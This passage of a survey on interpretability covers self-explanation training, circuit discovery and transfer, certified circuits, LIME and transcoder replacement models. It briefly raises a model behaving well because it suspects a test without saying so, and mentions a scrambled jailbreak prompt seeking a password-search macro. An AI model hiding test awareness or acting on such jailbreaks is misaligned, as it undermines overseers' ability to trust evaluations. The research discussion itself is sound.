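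*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models do better at this task. Prompting them with a rationale to guide the edits made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the model's answer. As in Chen and colleagues' study, more convincing explanations weren't more accurate. These results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' later findings, because a model might be able to identify roughly which features matter but not determine exactly how much a feature would have to change.

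### Training for predictability

We can score an explanation by how well it helps predict a model's behavior, and then train the model to improve that score. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using the reasoning that models write before answering. In one version, they added a cue to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. The model was rewarded if a simulator could use its reasoning to predict how it would answer without the cue. To earn the reward, the model's reasoning had to accurately show whether the cue had changed its answer.

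This training raised the simulator's score by 35 points on questions with cues. The score gives equal weight to detecting the cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. With more varied changes to the questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. Reporting one familiar kind of influence seems to be much easier to learn than explaining answers in general.

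Training like this could also raise the score by making the model's behavior fit its explanations, rather than making its explanations fit its behavior. To limit this, Hase and Potts also trained the model on some of its existing answers to the altered questions.

*Would this change your answer?*, which had found that tools for reading activations didn't improve predictions, used more varied examples for training. An AI investigator looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picked a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The input names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, since it made the mistake in only one of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

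They then trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior. Both improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and questions with planted cues. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations without this training.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that the training taught them facts about a model's behavior that an outsider could learn just as well, so the result isn't evidence that they consulted their own internal states. Mayne and colleagues' small advantage could still be real, since they tested different models and didn't train them for the task.

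Training the Qwen models to write full explanations was less successful. On new cases, their explanations helped weak readers but made strong readers predict worse than they would have from the conversation alone, because the explanations included specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

### Good predictions without a mechanism

*Self-CTRL* (2026), another project that trains models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". If this rule is accurate, a reader can use it to predict every refusal, which would be very useful for finding prompts that the model wrongly accepts or refuses. But the rule doesn't show how the refusals are produced, just as correct predictions in the digit example couldn't show whether the network computed its sums or looked them up. The developer might even have put a keyword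 filter in front of the model, so that the network plays no part in the refusals.

Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights describes it perfectly, but a person couldn't use the list to predict anything. Simulatability depends on what the reader can understand and already knows. In their study, readers could use common sense to fill gaps in an explanation. If a model explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers who know that pigs are omnivores would expect it to say that pigs can too. A model that didn't classify pigs as omnivores might say they can't and still be following its explanation.

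*Would this change your answer?* explicitly treats an explanation as a claim about behavior and makes no claim about internal computation. The paper acknowledges that predicting the result of an edited prompt has little value in itself, since anyone who can run the model could try the edit. It uses these cases as practice for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't mention it. Removing the signs of a test from the prompt might also change the task, so if the behavior changed, we couldn't tell whether the missing signs or the different task caused it.

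## Do circuits found on one set of prompts hold on another?

Unlike a rule about the word "bomb", a circuit specifies parts of the network and implies that the rest is hardly needed for the task. Researchers find circuits by running a network on a set of prompts, so a circuit can overfit those prompts, just as a description of a neuron can overfit the passages it was based on. The obvious check is to run the circuit on other prompts.

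### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one, in which a third name replaces the second "John" and nothing favors Mary over John any more. They then look at the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities.)

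To measure how much one connection matters, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace the value passing along that connection with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference drops a lot, the connection is important. This method, called activation patching, is slow because each connection needs its own run for every prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, put the number of connections at roughly 10,000 in GPT-2 Small and a million in Llama-3.1-8B.

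A faster method estimates every connection's effect at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula, which in words is

score = (clean value − corrupted value) × slope

where the slope is how fast the logit difference changes with the value. If the value goes from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4, the score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The slope may change between 2 and 5, so a popular version, EAP-IG, averages it over several points along the way. Researchers then average each connection's score over the dataset and keep the top few percent. Another method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output.

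To check the resulting circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every connection patched. If the logit difference in favor of Mary is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's, and scores can go above 1 or below 0. The score depends on what replaces the parts left out of the circuit. Seth and colleagues warn that switching from zeros to averages, for example, can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

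### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues scored their circuits on separate test prompts and found that a circuit can pass this test without corresponding to any single mechanism. Their tasks included addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, where the prompt places objects in boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. Each circuit contained the top 5 percent of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

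| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the first two circuits explains the other's task, but the third is faithful to both tasks. Of the third circuit's connections, 15 percent were only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, 28 percent in both and 2 percent in neither. So the method had mostly combined the two circuits into one. There was plenty of room for both, since 5 percent of a million connections is 50,000.

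Someone who treated the mixture as one task would have reported one mechanism with an excellent faithfulness score, and testing it on new prompts from the same mixture wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

### Moving the question

A model might use several mechanisms even within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For IOI, they added a third person, changed "gave" to "was given", or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the test prompts of a related variant. They counted a failure only if the circuit did worse than the related variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain.

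| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Failures on it can be large. In one set of prompts, eight objects were in eight boxes, and only the position of the object asked about varied. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer got steadily worse as the positions moved further apart, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

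The one-way results are harder to interpret. The circuit that transfers may contain everything the other variant needs and more, or the model may use two partly overlapping mechanisms. The discovery method may also have missed something. Rai and colleagues account for chance in the choice of test prompts, but not in the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) shows that the choice of discovery prompts can matter. EAP-IG sometimes failed to find a faithful circuit from a prompt, while circuits it found from paraphrases of that prompt worked on the original. The model therefore contained a faithful circuit for the original prompt, but the method had picked the wrong connections.

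### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used the same task in every condition and changed only the words. Each model read five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a control condition that drew on all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

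Circuits from different bands looked different. We can measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap between bands was 0.37. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared 54. Circuits for rarer words were also slightly larger. These differences might suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

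But two runs on the *same* band had an overlap of only 0.39 in that model. And when Makou and colleagues tested what the differences did, they found almost nothing specific to a band:

- They took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model this raised accuracy by 76 points on the condition the extra connections came from, and by 73 points on the others. The same number of random connections added 1 point.
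- Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99 percent or more of the gap between the common core and a full circuit, in every model but the smallest.
- They replaced the model's internal state at the end of a prompt with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time, practically the same as for replacements from the same band.

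In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on more common words, but circuits found on the more common bands scored only 72 percent on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger. Transfer was again high overall, but in four of the five models it was better from common words to rare words than the reverse.

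To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue for which to use. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a table memorized during training. Six models learned both rules, and separate ablations indicated that they used different components for each. In these models, circuits transferred almost perfectly between runs on the same rule (99.9 percent). Between rules they scored 58 percent, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all. So the method can detect two mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

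A looser evaluation, which according to Makou and colleagues most circuit studies use, would have hidden all of this. A component usually sends its output to many later components. The strict evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit and patches the rest, while the looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, switching to the looser evaluation raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points. A circuit that lacks most of the necessary connections can therefore look nearly complete, because the looser evaluation restores them.

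### Why transfer tells us more than overlap

Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail on a variant of their own task, while Makou and colleagues found that very different circuits are interchangeable. But Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed and changed the words, whereas Rai and colleagues mostly changed the form, for example by asking about another position or adding a person. A network may well need another mechanism to find the eighth object in a list, but it has less reason to need one for copying a rarer word. Rai and colleagues' closest task to the copying task is sequence completion, and all nine of those pairs transferred both ways.

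In both studies, overlap was also a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. Rai and colleagues' circuits had a median overlap of 0.54 when they transferred both ways, 0.55 when they transferred one way and 0.45 when they failed both ways. Makou and colleagues used different models and methods, but their circuits mostly transferred with an overlap of only 0.37.

This makes sense if a network has several routes to the same answer. In the small network where units A and B both copy the input, the circuits {A} and {B} have no overlap, yet each gives the right output on every input. A slight change in the prompts can change which route a discovery method picks. Circuits with the same parts may also do different computations. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on IOI in which the same attention head carried different signals depending on the wording of the prompt.

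A failed transfer between well-tested circuits is strong evidence that something is missing from the first one. A successful transfer is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because the mixed circuit was faithful to both of its tasks. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They grouped prompts by which connections scored highest on each one, and found a separate circuit for each group. The grouping separated different tasks completely. Within a task, it helped most with the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of those seven, different circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

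Wu, Tonin and Cevher are more pessimistic in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). The circuits they found for individual prompts in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Since a task can have any number of templates, they doubt that anyone can find a circuit for a whole task. But {A} and {B} would also show near-zero overlap, so this argument needs a transfer test as well. Rewording doesn't always change the circuit much, either. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade text. On one task, the circuit for a reworded instruction had 75 percent overlap with the original, compared with 65 to 70 percent between circuits from two halves of the same dataset.

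### How much of the difference comes from the method?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG many times on slightly different data. They recorded the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
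| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because the paraphrases cover two tasks and the others cover three. The errors are also high, even though Méloux and colleagues scored circuits on the same prompts used to find them, which they describe as common practice. Many of these circuits were very small. The procedure began with 30 connections and added more only until a path led from input to output. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this left between 3 and 12 connections, and the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Instability is unsurprising in circuits that match the model this poorly.

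The results are more telling on the greater-than task, which involves completing a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. The researchers tried seven combinations of settings on the same data. Six of the resulting circuits had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Someone who tried only one combination and published the result would not have known that others produced different circuits.

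Better scoring removes some of the noise. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a value by the average slope, which is wrong when the value changes unevenly. Suppose a value rises by 9 while the slope is 0 and then by 1 while the slope is 1. The real effect is 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, but EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the slope at that step. When they redrew the prompts, CEAP's circuits were often more stable than EAP-IG's and otherwise about as stable, with similar faithfulness. Makou and colleagues recommend running discovery at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

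### Does the circuit belong to the task?

Even a stable circuit may give little information about its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter for most examples of the task. It is specific if removing it hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models. For each example they took the top 10 percent of parts, and they defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity they computed

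specificity gap = accuracy lost when we remove the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when we remove another task's

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is 1 point. The table gives results for two scoring methods and two sizes of model part. A component is a whole attention head or MLP block.

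| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components are consistent, but they are also largely the same across tasks. In the Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing a whole MLP block damages almost anything a model does. On most tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing random components of the same kinds, so these circuits would have passed the standard test of necessity. But that test doesn't distinguish components that matter for a particular task, such as addition, from components that matter for everything.

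By contrast, circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but hardly any neuron recurs from one example to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested.

Li and Subramani suggest that circuits may share components because models learn a few general operations, such as retrieving something from the prompt, and use them for many tasks. The overlap would then be a discovery about the model rather than a defect of the method. Even so, a researcher who presents those shared components as "the addition circuit" has told us little about addition. Addition was also the only task with components specific to it. Removing the components found only in its circuit took away 95 percent of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on other tasks.

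Circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### The worst prompts

Most scores for circuits are averages, which can hide prompts where the circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts in three published circuits, which handle IOI, greater-than, and naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. It paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, and for each of the million pairs it measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. This is 0 if the two assign the same probability to every possible next token, and grows as their predictions differ more.

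| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their dataset had only eight objects, so untested objects may also cause failures. The greater-than circuit held up better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer was the same as the model's. Those cases were the worst because the clean prompt had a late year such as 94, which allows few answers, and the corrupted one had an early year such as 01, which allows nearly all of them.

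This was a harsher test than the circuits were built for. In the original IOI dataset, the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the names, but here the corrupted prompt could also have a different place and object. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the Python circuit used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file" that the circuit wrongly predicted. So some of the failures depend on what the researchers put into the rest of the network. But that shouldn't have mattered if the rest of the network were irrelevant to the task.

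Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless, because the faithfulness formula divides by the strength of the model's own preference. If the circuit misses by 0.1 on a prompt where the model's preference is 4, faithfulness is off by 0.025. If the preference is only 0.05, the same miss puts faithfulness off by 2. This is a good reason not to worry about a terrible faithfulness score on a prompt where the model has no clear preference, but it doesn't explain the results for the romantic objects, because KL divergence involves no such division.

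### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned the idea of repeated runs into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Find a circuit from the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part of the network is in the circuit.
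4. Include a part if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided. Undecided parts stay out of the final circuit.

The guarantee says that, with 99.9 percent confidence, the decisions hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or replacements, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

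We can see where this comes from. Suppose two datasets differ in r examples. With probability p<sup>r</sup>, step 1 deletes all of those examples, and what remains is the same for both datasets. A part's share of the votes can therefore differ between them by at most 1 − p<sup>r</sup>. A part that starts above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − p<sup>r</sup>) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. (A majority is all this calculation protects. The share could still drop below τ, and the part would then be undecided in a new run.)

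For images, the researchers usually set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95. This gives 1.17, which rounds to r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering 59 changes at the same τ would require a p of about 0.99, which leaves one example in a hundred for finding the circuit. That is possible only with large datasets.

In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits did as well as ordinary EAP-IG circuits with fewer connections. On IOI, for example, both reached 100 percent accuracy, but the certified circuit kept 13 percent of the connections and the ordinary one kept 30 percent. On new prompts for a harder version of IOI, where the two circuits were almost the same size, the certified circuit scored 91 percent and the ordinary one 85 percent. Anani and colleagues tuned the settings for each language task and reported the best results, which may make their method look somewhat better than it is.

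The largest gains were on images. Each of 100 classes, such as African crocodiles, had its own circuit in an image classifier, which was tested on photographs of that class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, certified circuits were right 94 percent of the time and ordinary ones 60 percent. But the full network was right only 7 percent of the time, so the certified circuits must have disagreed with it on at least 87 percent of the photographs. Every test image for the crocodile circuit shows a crocodile, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 percent. The results may show that certified circuits keep the parts that respond to crocodiles and drop those that respond to something else, which pictures of what the parts respond to support, but they don't show that the circuits match the network.

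The guarantee also covers only stability, and a stable circuit can have other flaws. For example, a method that selected the same general-purpose MLP blocks for every task would pass with a unanimous vote. A certificate also usually covers only a few edits to the dataset, while changing the question from the first box to the eighth changes every prompt.

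## Do simplified copies of a model match it on new kinds of input?

Unlike a circuit, which consists of the network's own parts, a surrogate is a separate, simpler model that researchers build to imitate the network. They hope that what they learn about the surrogate is also true of the network. A surrogate makes a definite prediction for any input, so we can easily check whether it still matches the network on new ones.

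### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time. It creates altered versions of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. For a text, LIME makes the altered versions by removing some of the words, and each word's coefficient in the linear model estimates how much that word matters.

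For example, suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 1 if it contains "free" or "prize", and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its score for a message that contains both words, and we fit a linear model to the first three versions in this table:

| Version of the message | Spam filter | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 1 |
| Only "free" | 1 | 1 |
| Only "prize" | 1 | 1 |
| Neither word | 0 | 1 |

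The fitted model is 1 + 0 × free + 0 × prize. It matches all three samples exactly, but it implies that neither word matters and is wrong about the fourth version. The exact fit was guaranteed because a model with three adjustable numbers can match any three scores for these versions. If we add the fourth version, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5 × free + 0.5 × prize, which gives both words some weight but is off by 0.25 on every version.

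LIME would normally avoid this mistake, because it can generate as many altered versions of the input as necessary. If it drops each word half the time, about a quarter of the versions will contain neither "free" nor "prize". But altered inputs can be unrealistic, and a surrogate that fits them well may fit real inputs worse. Some later methods therefore use real examples and give more weight to those near the input. They reuse the same limited set of examples for every explanation, and can overfit it.

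Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved a limit on how much worse such explanations can do on new inputs. Leaving out constants, it says that with high probability

error on new inputs ≤ error on the m examples + ρ × R × ln m

To find the error at an input, we use each explanation built for a nearby input to predict the network's output at this one, then average the squared mistakes. R measures how flexible the simple models are and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighborhoods of different examples overlap, and ranges from 1 if they all coincide to √m if none overlap.

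With 10,000 examples, and ignoring the logarithm, the last term is about 0.01 if the neighborhoods coincide and 100 × 0.01 = 1 if they don't overlap. Without overlap, adding examples never reduces the term, because each explanation depends on very few of them, like a row in a lookup table. Wider neighborhoods overlap more, but a simple model has more trouble fitting them. On several small datasets, Li and colleagues found widths that kept the fit good while ρ grew only like m<sup>0.2</sup>, which would make the last term about 0.06. They also found that explanations fit the examples used to build them better than held-out ones, though this gap mostly shrank as the neighborhoods widened.

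The limit applies to the average error, so the error of any single explanation could be much larger. It is also nearly useless for images, whose neighborhoods hardly overlap at practical widths. Most importantly here, it assumes the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

### Copies of a bracket-matching transformer

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested simplified copies of models on inputs from other distributions. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}", because it must match the most recent bracket still open. They scored the models on how well they predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

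Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to use the depth to find the right opening bracket. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each earlier position, the key, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In these models, each list had 32 numbers.

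The researchers simplified the second-layer head in three ways:

- In dimensionality reduction, they found the directions in which the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences varied most, and discarded the others.
- In clustering, they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the center of its group.
- In one-hot attention, they made the head give all its attention to the best match instead of spreading it over several positions.

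They then compared the copies with the originals on new sequences.

| New sequences | Accuracy of the original | Reduced or clustered copies | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | 100% | Close match | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

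A copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar patterns. Anyone who used the copy to predict the original's behavior would have expected the original to fail on new patterns that it handled almost perfectly.

The one-hot copy erred in the opposite direction, outperforming the original on some deeply nested sequences. On these, the original attended most to the correct bracket but gave enough attention to others to get the answer wrong, while the copy ignored the others and answered correctly. The copy was therefore a worse explanation of the original, even though it matched brackets better. Similarly, the rule for adding digits was correct arithmetic but a false account of the network that had memorized its answers.

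### What the simplification lost

A copy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At shallower depths, the two models made similar mistakes and tended to attend to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. Friedman and colleagues explain this by noting that one of the strongest directions separates odd depths from even ones, which is useful because there is always an even number of brackets between an opening bracket and its match. The simplified keys and queries kept this coarse information but lost some of the finer information about depth.

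Dimensionality reduction ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may have little to do with how much the network's output depends on them. Suppose one direction separates odd from even depths and accounts for 90 percent of the variation, while another separates depth 11 from depth 13 and accounts for 10 percent. If we keep only the first, we can no longer tell 11 from 13.

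The sequences used to choose the directions also contained no brackets nested more than ten levels deep. Friedman and colleagues think that adding deeper examples would reduce the gap in some cases, but a feature can vary little in any dataset and still be necessary for the right answer.

They found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java functions. They made simplified copies by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time, and compared them with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. The copies matched the original better on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models hadn't seen in training. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

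The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. In the worst case, where the researchers had cut one head from 64 dimensions to 16, the copy agreed with the original on 75 percent of characters in repeated words in Java and as few as 61 percent in other languages. The head was apparently an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what followed it.

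The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps. They compare their results to research on the retina, where early experiments used simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural images revealed cells that the simpler images could not, because these cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

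### Replacing every MLP block

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) simplified much more of a model at once in *Circuit Tracing*. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. In their version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks. They built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for every MLP block and keeping the attention layers. They then used this model to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on a given prompt.

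In one study, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own study. An agreement rate evidently means little unless we know which prompts and tokens it covers.

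Small errors can also add up, because each layer of the replacement model receives input that earlier errors have already changed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found this in image classifiers. Classification accuracy, which doesn't measure agreement with the original model, hardly changed when transcoders replaced every MLP block only for the token that summarizes the image. But errors built up when transcoders replaced the early blocks for the tokens that represent parts of the image. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator with 32 MLP blocks replaced produced images with the same overall composition but different textures and small objects.

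### Making the copy exact on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model's mistakes. At each layer and token they compute

error term = MLP output − transcoder's prediction

and add it back to the prediction. They also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model. The result, called a local replacement model, has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

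Suppose an MLP block outputs 10 on the first prompt and the transcoder predicts 8. The error term is 2, and adding it gives the correct 10. On a second prompt, the block outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 6. Adding the old error term gives 8, which is worse than the uncorrected prediction. A new prompt therefore needs new error terms, which we can compute only by running the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that the match holds "only on the given input".

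The exact match also isn't evidence that the features are right. If a broken transcoder always predicted 0, the error term for the first prompt would be 10, and the total would still be correct, because each error term is a correction stored for a single prompt, like a lookup table with one row.

Another measure is how much of the graph depends on error terms. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same kinds of changes to internal states in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They compare the local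 replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters that asked for a macro to search for passwords. At the scrambled words, nearly every node in the graph was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They consider this unsurprising because the prompt was so unlike typical text. It is the kind of jailbreak prompt that testingthewaters suggested for testing neuron descriptions.

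### Transcoders on unfamiliar text

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested transcoders on three kinds of shifted text: web pages newer than the models' training data, financial filings, and prompts meant to cause hallucinations. A transcoder builds its predictions from a fixed set of directions, one for each feature. If new text makes the MLP block use other directions, the transcoder can't reproduce that part of the output.

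The researchers used about 2,000 activations from the new text to adjust these directions to it, without changing when or how strongly each feature is active. The table shows how much the language model's prediction error changed when the transcoder's output replaced the real one, so lower is better.

| Text | GPT-2 Small, original | GPT-2 Small, adjusted | Pythia-1.4B, original | Pythia-1.4B, adjusted |
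|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer web pages | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Financial filings | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Hallucination prompts | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The adjustment removed nearly all the error in two of the tests on GPT-2, but much less in Pythia. For a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error only from 0.065 to 0.060. These comparisons show how much error the adjustment can remove, not how much the new text caused. In a small artificial network, Lim and colleagues could increase the shift gradually, and the error grew with it.

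Misaligned directions don't seem to be the whole problem. If a transcoder's features account for the model's output, removing the top features should have a large effect on that output. But when the researchers aligned GPT-2's transcoder perfectly by their own measure and skipped the second step of the adjustment, removing its top features had a smaller effect than before (0.44 compared with 0.74 on a normalized scale).

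The adjustment can also reverse an explanation. On a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American", the researchers measured how much the top three features favored nationalities over unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original directions and +1.39 with the adjusted ones, although the features and their activations were the same. This is only one prompt, but someone using the original transcoder would have concluded that these features worked against the right answer. The adjusted transcoder may be more accurate on this kind of text, but the text is now part of its discovery set, so we would have to test it on another unfamiliar kind.

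### Which features match the original?

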